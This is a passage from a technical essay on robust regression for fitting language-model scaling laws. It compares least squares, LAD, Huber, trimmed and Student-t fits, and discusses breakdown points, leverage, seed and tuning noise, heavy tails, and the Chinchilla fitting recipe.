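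The fit changes because the bad run is now five decades from the run at 10^20. Tilting the line about that point reduces the bad run's residual by 5 units and adds the same 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 units at the other runs, so the total absolute residual falls from 0.25 to 0.20. In this ladder, the switch happens when the bad run is below 10^16 FLOPs.

Leverage measures this pull for least squares. It is how much the fitted line rises at run j when that run's log-loss rises by 1, and it equals 1/n + (x_j − x̄)²/S_xx. The smallest run has a leverage of 0.60 in the original ladder and 0.81 in the stretched one. A run with a leverage of 0.81 pulls the line 81% of the way to itself, so the bad run's least-squares residual is only 0.047, while the good run at 10^18 has a residual of 0.075. A method that reduces the weight of runs with large residuals will therefore treat the good run as the more likely outlier.

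An isolated run at the top of a ladder has the same effect. With runs at 10^17, 10^18, 10^19, 10^20 and 10^23 FLOPs, an error of 0.25 in the largest run moves the LAD forecast to 0.70 and the least-squares forecast to 0.645. This case is more worrying because developers often check the extrapolation with one expensive run far above the others, and they usually can't afford to repeat it. At the bottom of the ladder, if the developer trains the 10^15 model twice and only one copy is bad, the LAD forecast returns to 0.40.

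How many bad runs LAD can tolerate depends on where they are in the ladder. In the original ladder, LAD still forecasts 0.40 if the runs at 10^18 and 10^20 are both 0.25 too high. If the two smallest runs are too high instead, a range of lines tie for the smallest total absolute residual, and their forecasts run from 0.07 to 0.21. Least squares forecasts 0.125 for the same runs.

*Breakdown Points and Variation Exponents of Robust M-Estimators in Linear Models* (Mizera and Müller, 1999) derives the general breakdown rule for experiments whose inputs are free of error, which suits a training ladder because the developer chooses the compute. A set of bad runs can break LAD if some tilt or shift of the line changes its predictions at those runs by at least as much, in total, as at all the other runs. For a straight line, this limits the breakdown point to about 1/4 in a large ladder, which evenly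 spaced runs achieve. The five evenly spaced runs have a higher breakdown point, 2/5, because the number of bad runs needed to break the fit is rounded up to a whole number. Moving the smallest run to 10^15 reduces it to 1/5, the same as for least squares. The rule also covers Huber fits because it depends only on how the penalty behaves at very large residuals, where the Huber loss grows in proportion to the residual, as LAD's does.

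Fox and Weisberg give 29% for LAD without stating any conditions, but He and colleagues derived that number for evenly spaced runs and a line that must pass through the origin. The result of a simulation by Fox and Weisberg is closer to the lower figure. They added a cluster of bad points to 100 good ones, and LAD stayed reasonably near the good line with up to 30 bad points (23% of the total). With 75 or 100 bad points, it did no better than least squares.

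He and colleagues also connect the breakdown point, a worst-case measure, with the probability of large misses under heavy-tailed noise. They compare the chance that a fit is off by more than some large amount a with the chance that a single error exceeds a. With power-law tails, the first chance falls no faster than the second for least squares. A LAD fit is off by a very large amount only if about as many runs have large errors at once as it takes to break the fit. Under Student-t noise with 3 degrees of freedom, the chance of a single error above a falls like 1/a³. In the evenly spaced ladder, LAD needs two such errors, so the chance of an equally large miss falls at least about as fast as 1/a⁶, and doubling a divides it by roughly 64 instead of 8. With the smallest run at 10^15, one bad run is enough again, and the guaranteed rate returns to 1/a³.

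### Methods with a high breakdown point

One response to leverage is to give runs less weight when their x is extreme. Rousseeuw's *Least Median of Squares Regression* (1984) points out that the methods of this type then in use had breakdown points of at most 1/(p + 1), where p is the number of constants in a linear formula. That limit is a third for a straight line and a sixth for a formula with five constants. A more basic objection for scaling laws is that the extreme runs determine the slope, and developers choose those unusual scales deliberately.

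Rousseeuw instead proposed minimizing the median of the squared residuals. The closely related least trimmed squares (LTS) minimizes the sum of the m smallest squared residuals, with m a little over half the number of runs. For a straight line and five runs, m is 3, so LTS fits the three runs that lie closest to a common line and ignores the other two. It forecasts 0.40 whether the bad run is at 10^17 or at 10^15, because the good runs all lie exactly on one line.

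S-estimators choose the line whose residuals have the smallest spread, using a robust measure of spread computed from all the residuals. For each candidate line, this measure is the scale s at which the average of ρ(r/s) equals a fixed constant, where ρ is a penalty that stops growing for large residuals. MM-estimators, which Yohai introduced in *High Breakdown-Point and High Efficiency Robust Estimates for Regression* (1987), start from the line and scale of such a fit and compute a more efficient one. The second stage often uses Tukey's bisquare loss, which gives a run the weight [1 − (r/k)²]² if |r| < k and zero otherwise. With k = 4.685σ, the bisquare is 95% efficient under normal noise.

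Losses like the bisquare are called redescending because a run's influence on the fit first grows with its residual and then falls back toward zero. This lets the fit ignore a run with a very large residual, but it also creates several local minima, so the result depends on the starting line. In the stretched ladder, a bisquare fit that starts from least squares gives the bad run a weight of 96% and the good run at 10^18 a weight of 90%. A bisquare fit that starts from LTS, with a sensible noise scale, gives the bad run zero weight.

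Fox and Weisberg compare least-squares and robust fits by regressing the prestige of 45 occupations on income and education. Ministers and railroad conductors are unusual in both, and have enough leverage to distort the fit. The least-squares coefficient on income is 0.60 with all occupations and 0.87 without those two. A Huber fit to the full data gives 0.70 and an MM fit gives 0.78, so both remove only part of the distortion.

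High-breakdown methods lose accuracy when there are few runs. If all five runs in the original ladder are sound and have errors of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0 and −0.01, least squares forecasts 0.39, LAD 0.38 and LTS 0.47. The LTS forecast is higher because the errors put the first three runs on a line that is a little too shallow. There are ten ways to choose three runs out of five, and in a noisy ladder one of the ten will often line up by accident. LTS also has no better breakdown point than LAD here. Mizera and Müller's upper limit for any sensible regression method is 2/5 for five runs at different scales, and LAD already reaches it when the spacing is even. LTS has the advantage in the stretched ladder, where the limit is still 2/5 but LAD's breakdown point has fallen to 1/5.

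The other danger is that most of the runs may not show the curve's true shape. Suppose the first three runs lie on the old line, but the loss then falls more slowly, leaving the last two runs 0.02 and 0.05 above it. LTS drops both and forecasts 0.40 from the three smallest models. LAD forecasts 0.46 and least squares 0.47, while extending the slope between the last two runs would give 0.54. Fox and Weisberg advise against very-high-breakdown fits unless there is good reason to trust the formula, because such fits hide the signs that it has the wrong shape. In a scaling law, those signs are most likely to appear in the largest runs, which matter most for the forecast.

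### When the fit also estimates the floor

The examples so far fix the irreducible loss E at zero. LAD is much more fragile when E is estimated from the data. When we fit L = E + A/C^α by LAD to the log-losses of the original ladder, with the bad run at 10^17, the correct curve still has a total absolute residual of 0.25. But a curve with E = 1.84 nats passes exactly through the bad run and two good ones, and its total is only 0.11. This curve's forecast log-loss at 10^24 is 0.64, or 1.90 nats instead of 1.49. Least squares gives a log-loss of about 0.7, so LAD removes little of the error. A Huber fit with a very small threshold does nearly the same as LAD.

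The extra constant causes this because it lets the curve bend to fit the bad run. LTS with four of the five runs does recover 0.40, since the four good runs lie exactly on one curve. But if LTS leaves out the good run at 10^18 and keeps the bad one, it can find a curve that passes within 0.02 of all four remaining runs. Noise of about 0.01 could easily make this wrong subset fit better than the right one.

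Most of the theory of breakdown covers linear formulas. Extending it to nonlinear ones is awkward because a fitted constant can go to infinity while the curve hardly moves, or stay finite while the curve becomes useless. Stromberg and Ruppert (1989), in *Breakdown in Nonlinear Regression*, define breakdown by the fitted curve instead of its constants. Their breakdown point at a given input is the smallest share of bad data that can push the fitted value as far from its original value as the formula allows. With n data points, least squares has a breakdown point of 1/n for nearly every formula. For many curves that can take any value, least trimmed squares and the least median of squares have a breakdown point close to one half.

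Breakdown is less simple for curves with a lower limit, such as a scaling law with a known E. Bad runs can pull the fitted curve down to that limit, depending on how large the good runs' residuals are relative to their heights above it. If the good runs fit closely and lie well above the limit, Stromberg and Ruppert's bounds on the breakdown point are again close to one half. This condition usually holds in a training ladder, where excess losses are tenths of a nat and residuals are hundredths or less. The bounds do not cover a law whose E is also estimated. Müller and Schäfer, in *Designs with High Breakdown Point in Nonlinear Models*, add that the breakdown point of LTS depends on the choice of inputs, and that a standard method for calculating it fails for some nonlinear formulas. A forecast of 1.90 nats instead of 1.49 would ruin a training plan, but it is not a breakdown in Stromberg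 and Ruppert's sense.

### Estimating the tail with a Student-t likelihood

Instead of choosing a threshold, one can assume that the errors follow a Student-t distribution and estimate how heavy its tails are. For n runs, the fit minimizes

n log s + ((ν + 1)/2) Σ log(1 + r_j²/(νs²))

plus a term that depends only on ν and n. Here s is the scale of the noise and ν is the number of degrees of freedom. A large ν gives nearly least squares, and ν = 1 gives the Cauchy distribution. The data determine the scale, so no separate estimate is necessary.

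The Cauchy penalty grows like a logarithm, so doubling an already large residual adds only a fixed amount to the penalty. This protects the fit against leverage, which LAD cannot do. In the stretched ladder, the Cauchy penalty with s fixed at 0.01 totals 6.4 for the correct line and 11.1 for the LAD line, so the Cauchy fit stays close to the correct line and forecasts about 0.40. Mizera and Müller prove that Cauchy fits have the highest breakdown point of any sensible regression method when the scale is fixed, and report that this remains approximately true when the scale is estimated as part of the fit. *Breakdown points of t-type regression estimators*, by He, Simpson and Wang, studies a version that also weights the residuals to limit the influence of extreme inputs, and the breakdown point of this version can reach one half.

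These guarantees apply to the global minimum. Mizera and Müller describe data sets in which moving a single observation sends a local minimum to infinity but leaves the global minimum in place. A program that starts from one guess may find the wrong minimum, so starting from many is safer.

Small ladders can also make the likelihood infinite. If a curve can pass exactly through p of the n runs, this happens as s shrinks toward zero whenever ν is below p/(n − p). For a straight line and five runs, the limit is 2/3. For a law with five constants and nine runs, it is 1.25, which rules out a Cauchy fit (ν = 1) unless s is kept away from zero. A program that searches freely over ν can return a meaningless perfect fit to a few runs. Setting a lower limit on ν or s prevents this.

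Few ladders have enough runs to estimate the tail well. Under Student-t noise with 3 degrees of freedom (ν = 3), more than half of 20-run ladders would contain no error above five times the median size, and their residuals could look normal. With 100 runs, only about 4% of ladders would lack such an error. For a small ladder, fitting the law at several fixed values of ν, such as 3, 10 and infinity, and comparing the forecasts is more informative than estimating ν. If the forecast barely changes, the tail doesn't matter for that forecast.

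### Skewed noise changes what the fit estimates

All the efficiency figures above are for symmetric errors. When errors are asymmetric, the mean and median loss at each scale generally differ. Least squares estimates the mean and LAD estimates the median, so more data will not make the two fits converge. If the errors have a longer tail toward high losses, the least-squares curve will typically be above the LAD curve.

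If the skew is the same at every scale, the least-squares and least-absolute-deviation (LAD) lines are parallel and differ only by a constant. If the skew changes with scale, their slopes also differ. Suppose each run's log-loss exceeds the best attainable value by a random amount with an exponential distribution, whose median is 69% of its mean. Let the mean excess be 0.10 at 10^17 FLOPs and fall by 0.02 per decade to 0.02 at 10^21. Such a decline could occur if good settings are rarer among small models, as Lourie and colleagues found. With unlimited runs at each of the five scales, the least-squares slope is −0.140 per decade and the LAD slope is −0.134, while the true slope of the best attainable loss is −0.120. At 10^24 FLOPs, the least-squares forecast is 0.36 and the LAD forecast is 0.372, while the best attainable log-loss is 0.40.

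LAD does a little better in this illustration, but neither method estimates the best attainable loss, and both forecasts are too optimistic. A robust penalty cannot correct for poor tuning that affects most of the small runs.

LAD has the practical advantage of estimating the median loss whether one fits the losses or the log-losses, provided the formula is right, because taking logarithms does not change which run is in the middle. Least squares on log-losses estimates the mean log-loss, and exponentiating it gives a value slightly below the mean loss.

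A Huber fit estimates a value between the mean and the median that depends on the threshold δ. Feng and Wu (2025), in *Understanding Robust Machine Learning for Nonparametric Regression with Heavy-Tailed Noise*, illustrate this with a skewed distribution that has mean zero, median −0.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.1. With a fixed δ, the Huber fit misses the mean at every input, even with unlimited data. It is about 0.12 too low when δ is 1 and 0.02 too low when δ is 3.

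Theorists often prove that a robust fit comes close to the lowest attainable average Huber loss. Feng and Wu argue that this doesn't guarantee accurate predictions on new data, because the curve with the lowest average Huber loss may not be the true mean, and changing the threshold δ changes both that curve and the units of the comparison. They propose measuring the squared distance between the fitted curve and the true mean instead. If the average of |y|^(1+ε) is finite for some ε above zero, where y is the observed value, the two measures agree up to a term of order δ^(−2ε). For noise with finite variance, ε can be 1, and the term shrinks like 1/δ². Feng and Wu recommend letting δ grow with the amount of data, so that this bias disappears while the fit keeps some protection against extreme errors.

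Their theorems concern very flexible curves, and they note that a fixed threshold is often adequate when observations greatly outnumber constants. Their "out-of-sample" error averages over new inputs from the same distribution as the old ones, whereas a scaling-law forecast is for a model far larger than any in the fit. Still, the warning about Huber loss applies to anyone choosing between thresholds. A smaller δ lowers the Huber loss of every curve, so that loss on the fitted runs cannot show which δ is better. A fairer test is to hold out the largest runs, fit the others with each threshold, and compare the forecast errors in nats.

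## How noisy are the losses, and are their tails heavy?

Whether a robust fit is worth using depends partly on the size and distribution of the errors in final losses. In a well-run ladder, retraining the same model with a new random seed usually changes its loss by about 1% or less, and in the best measurements these changes look close to normally distributed. Poor tuning causes larger errors, which nearly always raise the loss and are worst in small models.

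### Random seeds and data order

The random seed determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. Measuring its effect requires training the same model many times and changing only the seed. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, did this with ResNet18, an image classifier. They first trained 1,024 copies with randomly chosen hyperparameters, then picked eight of these hyperparameter settings, from poor to excellent, and retrained the model 128 times with each.

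The error rates closely followed a normal distribution for all but the worst setting. Their standard deviation was larger for poor settings and levelled off at about 0.12 percentage points for good ones. The good settings misclassified roughly 30% of images, so their relative scatter was about 0.4%.

Samples of 128 are large enough to reveal a moderately heavy tail. If the noise had followed a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, each sample would have contained about four errors more than five times the median size. Under normal noise, only about one sample in ten would contain any. Rare accidents are harder to exclude, because even if all 896 runs of the seven better settings were sound, the true accident rate could be as high as 1 in 300.

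The evidence for language models is less direct. Lourie, He and Cho also trained a 33-million-parameter language model once with each of 1,024 random settings, so they could not observe the seed noise by itself. But a distribution that combines a tuning shortfall with normal seed noise matched the best 44% of the losses well.

Most scaling-law studies train each configuration once. *Practical Scaling Laws* calls this standard practice and follows it in three of its own four experiments. It also reanalyzes language models that Muennighoff and colleagues trained on repeated data. Of the 232 combinations of model size, unique data and total training tokens, 18 have 2 to 17 runs each. The median spread in loss within these 18 groups is 0.027 nats, or around 1% of a typical loss, but three groups have spreads of 0.17 to 0.36 nats.

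Those three spreads are 6 to 13 times the median. Larger groups have wider spreads, but under normal noise the gap between the highest and lowest of 17 runs is typically only about four times the gap between two runs. The three groups may therefore contain a few unusually bad runs, or their runs may have differed in some setting besides the seed.

Accurate forecasts set an upper bound on the noise, because noise in the held-out runs adds to the forecast error. *Practical Scaling Laws* fits an extended formula to about 400 language models from the Farseer study, which used a single training recipe. The formula predicted the held-out tenth of runs with the most compute to within a root-mean-square log-error of 0.005, so random noise in those runs can be little more than 0.5%. The same test on the reconstructed Chinchilla data gives an upper bound of about 0.8%.

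### Finite evaluation sets

Developers measure loss on a limited sample of text, so the measurement has sampling error. If the average loss per document has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across documents, the average over 10,000 documents has a standard error of 0.005 nats. *Practical Scaling Laws* holds out 2,000 documents to evaluate its models of children's stories, which would give a standard error of 0.011 nats. An average over thousands of documents is close to normal even if the losses of single documents are skewed, so sampling error is unlikely to produce a heavy tail.

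Most of this error doesn't appear as scatter either. Developers usually test every model in a ladder on the same documents, so an unusually difficult sample raises all the losses together. Most of the error then goes into the fitted value of the irreducible loss E. For example, if the document losses of two models have a correlation of 0.98, the difference between their mean losses over 10,000 documents has a standard error of only 0.001 nats.

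For the image classifiers, for example, an error rate of 30% on 50,000 images, the size of the standard ImageNet validation set, has a sampling error of about 0.2 percentage points. The scatter between seeds can be smaller than this, at 0.12 points, because every copy classified the same images.

### Values read off published plots

Researchers who reanalyze someone else's training runs sometimes have to recover the data from a plot, as in the replication of the Chinchilla fit. A later blog post, *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf*, repeated the extraction and got model sizes that differed from the replication's by about 10%. The difference arose because the blogger had placed one reference line at 40 billion parameters instead of 39.554 billion. The correct position supported the replication's values.

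Extrapolation turned a 1% difference in the line's position into a difference of nearly 10%. The blogger had set the axis scale from two lines less than half a decade apart, and the smallest models were about three decades away.

The effect on the fit was modest. With the mistaken sizes, the constant A rose from 514.0 to 548.5, and the other constants barely changed. For a model of 1 billion parameters, a 10% error in size changes the predicted loss by about 0.012 nats. Errors of this kind vary smoothly along the axis, so they distort the curve without creating outliers. (The five outlying runs in the reconstructed Chinchilla data are a separate matter.)

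Extraction can also be very accurate. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recovered the training runs behind Meta's Llama 3 scaling law from a published plot and repeated Meta's fit. The exponent for how the optimal amount of training data grows with compute was 0.5368, compared with the 0.537 Meta had reported.

### Loss spikes and failed runs

Most of the spikes described earlier end too soon to affect the final loss, and averaging the last few checkpoints reduces the effect of a late one. *Practical Scaling Laws* instead uses the lowest validation loss reached during training. This ignores spikes but favors lucky measurements, so the losses are slightly too low.

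Training runs seem to fail outright only rarely, even with poor settings. In their main experiment, Lourie and colleagues (2026) drew learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.1, and reported only 2 failed runs out of 3,816. A bad setting therefore usually produces a finished model with a high loss. This is worse for a scaling law than a crash, because nobody would include a crashed run in the fit.

A finished model rarely does worse than random guessing, which gives a loss of 10.37 nats with 32,000 possible tokens, so final losses can't have infinite variance. Calling them heavy-tailed can only mean that errors several times the typical size are more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

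### Imperfect tuning

Lourie and colleagues kept random seeds fixed across runs, so the differences between models of the same size came mainly from hyperparameters. The final losses were spread broadly and evenly at 4 million parameters, but formed a peak close to the best achievable loss at 268 million.

The share of settings within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. At about four characters per token, 0.1 bits per character is 0.28 nats per token, many times the usual seed noise. The table shows how often a random search would find no setting within that margin.

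| Settings tried | Chance of missing at 4 million parameters | Chance of missing at 134 million |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72% | 27% |
| 16 | 27% | 0.5% |
| 64 | 0.5% | Almost zero |

Four settings at the larger size are about as good as sixteen at the smaller. The fit depends heavily on the number of settings. With 4 per size, Lourie and colleagues could see no scaling law, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

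Tuning errors are skewed because any departure from the best setting raises the expected loss. Near that setting, the loss is approximately quadratic, so the settings whose loss is within x of the minimum fill an ellipsoid with a width proportional to √x. Their share of the search space is therefore proportional to x^(γ/2), where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning the number of independent directions that affect the loss.

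If a developer tries M random settings and keeps the best, the chance that its loss is still more than x above the minimum is approximately

exp(−M(x/R)^(γ/2))

where R is a constant that depends on how wide the search is. The typical shortfall therefore shrinks like M^(−2/γ), which is also the rate Lourie and colleagues derive. The formula gives the shape of the errors too.

| Effective hyperparameters, γ | Trying 4 times as many settings divides the shortfall by | Chance of exceeding 3 times the median shortfall | Chance of exceeding 10 times |
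|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 30% | 11% |
| 2 | 4 | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.7% | Almost zero |

Lourie and colleagues found that γ falls toward 1 as models grow. A large model's tuning errors are therefore easier to reduce by searching, but they have a longer tail relative to their typical size. Even a modest search may make these errors so small that seed noise hides them. Large models' total error could then look nearly normal again, while small models still have upward errors of a few hundredths of a nat or more.

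Searching can also introduce a small error in the other direction. If 100 settings are equally good and seed noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 nats, the lowest of the 100 losses will be about 0.025 nats too low on average. Retraining the winning setting with new seeds removes this bias.

### Residuals from six real experiments

Czech and colleagues examined the residuals of six experiments, including Chinchilla and Llama 3, in which researchers had trained models of various sizes at several fixed compute budgets. After cleaning the data, they fitted the standard five-constant law and used the spread of the residuals to choose realistic noise levels of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 nats for their simulations. The highest level is large for a forecast, because at Chinchilla's scale it takes nearly three doublings of compute to lower the loss by 0.05 nats.

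These figures probably overstate the random noise, because residuals also include errors in the formula. They are still the relevant scale for choosing a Huber threshold, which applies to residuals whatever their cause.

Czech and colleagues also checked whether the noise changes with compute. They used Levene's test to compare the spread of residuals across budgets and the Kruskal-Wallis test to compare their typical level. Most experiments gave high p-values and so no strong evidence of a difference. That supports assuming equal noise in simulations, but it is weak evidence that the noise is equal. With ten runs at a budget, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation extends from 0.69 to 1.83 times the estimate, so the tests could easily miss a twofold difference. The fit also included an adjustment for each budget, which may have removed differences in level.

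Neither test concerns the shape of the tails, and the cleaning had already removed the most extreme points. Removing outliers can make heavy-tailed noise look much closer to normal. For Student-t noise with 3 degrees of freedom, discarding errors larger than five times the median absolute error removes only 3% of the runs but halves the variance.

One step used to discard points predicted each run's loss by fitting a spline, a smooth curve, through the other runs at the same budget, then flagged runs that were far from their predictions. All 28 flagged runs were at the ends of the range of model sizes, with sound runs on only one side.

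Random errors would occur throughout the range, not only at the ends. The spline has to extrapolate at the ends, so its predictions are less accurate there and it may flag good runs. Models far from the best size for their budget may also be harder to tune, or may not follow the formula. The method could have flagged isolated bad runs in the middle of the range but found none, which suggests that large random errors were rare in these six experiments.

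### What can look like a heavy tail

Combining runs with different amounts of noise can create an apparent heavy tail even if the noise at each scale is normal. Suppose half of a ladder's runs are small models whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.04, and the other half are larger models with a standard deviation of 0.01. About 1 in 15 of the pooled errors is more than five times the median absolute error, compared with 1 in 32 for the Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and 1 in 1,340 for a single normal distribution.

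A Huber fit would limit the influence of some of the noisy small models here, but weighting each run by the inverse of its variance would be more efficient. Repeated runs at each scale can provide the noise estimates these weights require.

Misspecification can also make residuals look heavy-tailed. When a single law was fitted to all the looped language models described earlier, the largest residual was 3.6 times the root-mean-square residual. Normal residuals would produce a maximum that extreme only about 4% of the time. The large residuals came from the formula, and they vanished when each architecture had its own law.

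A wrong formula is particularly likely to produce a few huge residuals if it fails in only one region of the data. For a model with 1 million parameters trained on 1 million tokens, the replicated Chinchilla constants give a loss of about 19 nats, well above the 10.37 nats of random guessing. Lourie and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in their shortest training runs, which fitted the law poorly. Dropping the two smallest amounts of training data for each model size noticeably improved predictions for larger models.

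*Practical Scaling Laws*, which uses a Huber threshold of 0.05, attributes its heavy-tailed log-residuals to runs near saturation. Taking logarithms can magnify small errors only when the loss is close to zero. The formula's estimated floor for MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, is 0.07 nats. An error of 0.01 nats is about 14% of the loss at that floor, but only 0.4% of the 2.3-nat loss from random guessing.

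In ordinary language-model ladders, losses rarely fall much below 2 nats, so taking logarithms does little to stretch the tail. The paper does not test the tail's shape, and its explanation is more convincing for its digit experiment than for the five sets of language models it analyzes.

### Heavy-tailed gradients

Much of the literature on heavy tails in deep learning concerns gradients rather than final losses. The gradient shows how to change the weights to reduce the loss. Each training step estimates it from a batch of examples, and the difference between this estimate and the gradient over all the data is gradient noise. Simsekli and colleagues argued in 2019 that a heavy-tailed stable distribution describes this noise better than a normal distribution.

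Critics have questioned how to measure such a tail. The gradients of a network's millions of weights differ greatly in scale, so pooling the noise across weights can make its tail look heavy, for the same reason that pooling small and large models can. Averaging over a larger batch also brings the noise closer to a normal distribution if the gradients of single examples have finite variance.

Even if gradient noise is heavy-tailed, the final losses need not be. Consider one direction in weight space, where x is the distance from the best value, h is the curvature of the loss, η is the learning rate and ξ is the gradient noise. Each step changes x as follows:

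x_(t+1) = (1 − ηh)x_t − ηξ_t

The excess loss is hx²/2. One large value of ξ pushes x away from zero, but each later step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηh. If ηh is 0.01, less than 1/20,000 of the displacement remains after 1,000 steps.

This decay is not enough if ξ has infinite variance, because x then has a heavy tail too, and squaring x makes the tail of the excess loss heavier still. But developers of language models usually clip gradients, scaling down any that exceed a set size. The noise in each step then has a finite variance σ², and the average excess loss settles at about ησ²/4. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training reduces this excess. The total excess loss also combines many directions, which tends to make its distribution closer to normal.

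Lourie and colleagues found that decaying the learning rate cut the mean squared error of their extrapolated law by 98%. Part of that improvement plausibly comes from reducing this leftover noise, although decay may help in other ways.

Repeated training tests for heavy tails more directly than any argument from gradients. Lourie, He and Cho trained their image classifiers by stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which doesn't rescale gradients as the optimizers for most language models do. The final error rates were close to normally distributed, whatever the shape of the gradient noise. An extreme step could still leave an occasional run permanently worse, and that run would appear as an isolated outlier.

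Other heavy-tailed quantities in deep learning are even weaker evidence about errors in final losses. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) lists gradient norms, loss curves and the eigenvalues of several matrices. In the loss curves, the power law describes the trend, not the noise. In the paper's experiments, smaller batches gave the weight matrices of a small image classifier heavier-tailed spectra. Those tails describe variation within one trained network, whereas a scaling-law fit depends on variation between runs.

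### How many runs would settle the question?

The usual way to measure a power-law tail is the Hill estimator. Sort the absolute errors from largest to smallest as X_1, X_2 and so on, and choose a number k of extreme values. The estimated tail index is

α̂ = k / Σ log(X_i/X_(k+1)), summing from i = 1 to k

The estimator's standard error is roughly α̂/√k. An index below 2 indicates infinite variance. The table shows what the estimator would typically give for three kinds of noise when k is 5% of the runs.

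| Noise | Typical estimate | Standard error, 100 runs | Standard error, 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6.0 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Cauchy | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Normal noise has no power-law tail, so the estimated tail index of 6 reflects only the range of errors used. The Student-t estimate is also below its true index of 3, because the largest 5% of errors extend into the middle of the distribution.

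A hundred runs are usually enough to distinguish Cauchy noise from normal noise, but too few to establish whether noise like the Student-t has finite variance. That requires a tail index above 2, and an estimate of 2.7 with a standard error of 1.2 is compatible with values well below that. About 1,300 runs would be needed to put the estimate two standard errors above 2. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a little over 400 models for the original Chinchilla study, and their residuals also reflect misspecification and differences in noise between scales.

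Repeating one configuration many times avoids both complications, because it requires no formula. For small models, it also takes little compute. Lourie and colleagues calculate that a single run with 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million, if training data grows in proportion to model size. A study of 1,300 seeds at 4 million parameters would use about 2% of the compute of the larger run. It could measure the tail well at that size, though larger models might have different kinds of accidents.

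### Averaging over seeds

If seed noise is close to normal, averaging over seeds is the natural way to reduce it. *Practical Scaling Laws* averages ten seeds for each configuration in its MNIST experiment, which cuts the noise by about two-thirds.

The benefit of repeating runs in a training ladder depends on which ones a developer repeats. For the earlier ladder of five runs between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOPs, the forecast at 10^24 has 1.64 times the standard deviation of a single run. Training each of the three smallest models ten times and averaging the results lowers this to 1.42 times and uses 9% more compute. Noise in the largest run limits further gains, because even if the other four losses were perfectly accurate, the forecast would still have 1.2 times the standard deviation of a single run.

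A bad run makes the average of a group of replicates less reliable. *Practical Scaling Laws* warns against treating its averages as precise for the three groups with very wide spreads. The median of three runs does not depend on how bad the worst one is, but under normal noise it is 74% as efficient as the average.

Repeating a run with new seeds does not correct the error from a badly chosen learning rate. If the smallest model's settings leave its log-loss 0.05 too high, the average of ten runs with different seeds will still be about 0.05 too high, and the forecast will be 0.04 too low. Until the small models are well tuned, a developer will usually gain more by using those extra runs to try different settings.

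## What changes when the same runs are fitted both ways?

The most common method for fitting scaling laws is already robust, so the question of whether they need robust regression is partly out of date. Mlodozeniec and Frei describe the Huber loss on log-residuals, with a threshold δ of 0.001, as the usual choice. Hoffmann and colleagues introduced it with the Chinchilla formula in 2022, and recent papers still use it. Schaipp (2026) uses it in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* to fit a law that separates batch size from the number of training steps. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) uses it to fit a law with a term for data quality, and adds a least-squares fit as a secondary check.

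It is hard to say how many papers follow the recipe. Czech and colleagues cite a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, over half of which did not fully specify the optimizer, the penalty or the starting values.

On the Chinchilla data, replacing least squares with a Huber fit changes the predicted loss of a large model by about 0.04 nats but barely changes the recommended balance between model size and data.

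### The usual recipe is close to LAD

A Huber threshold of 0.001 on log-losses corresponds to a residual of 0.0025 nats at a loss of 2.5 nats. At Czech and colleagues' realistic noise levels of 0.01 to 0.05 nats, most residuals exceed this threshold and fall where the Huber penalty is linear.

The table shows this for normal noise. Efficiency is relative to least squares, and pure LAD would have an efficiency of 64%.

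| Noise, in nats | Noise in log-loss | Residuals within the threshold | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0026 | 0.001 | 67% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 20% | 72% |
| 0.02 | 0.008 | 10% | 68% |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 4% | 65% |

The first row is the noise that Hoffmann and colleagues measured when they trained five models with 1.1 billion parameters on random subsets of their data. The average loss was 2.488 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.00257. If residuals contained only this noise, a threshold of 0.001 would be about one standard deviation, and the fit would be an ordinary Huber fit with a slightly low threshold. (Five runs give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.0015 to 0.0074 nats.)

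The actual residuals are larger. *Chinchilla Scaling* reports a log-likelihood of 879.77 for its best fit to 240 runs, using a probability distribution that corresponds to the Huber loss. With such a small threshold, this is almost exactly a double exponential distribution, for which the maximum log-likelihood is

−n(log 2b + 1)

where n is the number of runs and b is the mean absolute log-residual. Solving for b gives 0.0047, or about half a percent. Between 13% and 19% of the residuals would then be within the threshold, depending on whether their distribution is closer to a normal or a double exponential.

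Some of this scatter comes from how the researchers recovered the data. They read each loss from the color of a point, on a logarithmic scale with 256 colors between 2 and 5 nats. Neighboring colors differ by about 0.0036 in log-loss, so rounding alone can cause an error of up to 0.0018. Even if the formula were perfect and training had no randomness, this rounding would put over 40% of the residuals outside the threshold.

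For normal noise of 0.01 to 0.05 nats, the usual recipe gives standard errors about 18% to 24% larger than those of least squares. That is a modest loss of precision to accept if some runs are badly wrong, but it is well above the 2% or 3% increase from a textbook Huber fit.

### Two Huber fits can be very different

The term "Huber fit" does not mean the same thing in every paper, because the thresholds differ so much. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) sets δ to 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation of the losses from their median. This is a standard way to estimate the spread of noise, but here it measures the spread of the losses, which comes mostly from the scaling law. For the five-run ladder used earlier, whose losses range from 3.46 to 2.14 nats, it would give a threshold of about 0.5 nats, which is larger than almost every plausible residual. The paper acknowledges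 that the fit reduces to ordinary least squares when the noise is small.

The threshold's units also matter. The usage example for *vpnls*, Open-Athena's fitting software that accompanies Czech and colleagues' paper, applies a threshold of 0.001 to losses in nats, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues apply the same number to the logarithms of losses. At a loss of 2.5 nats, the threshold in the *vpnls* example is 2.5 times stricter.

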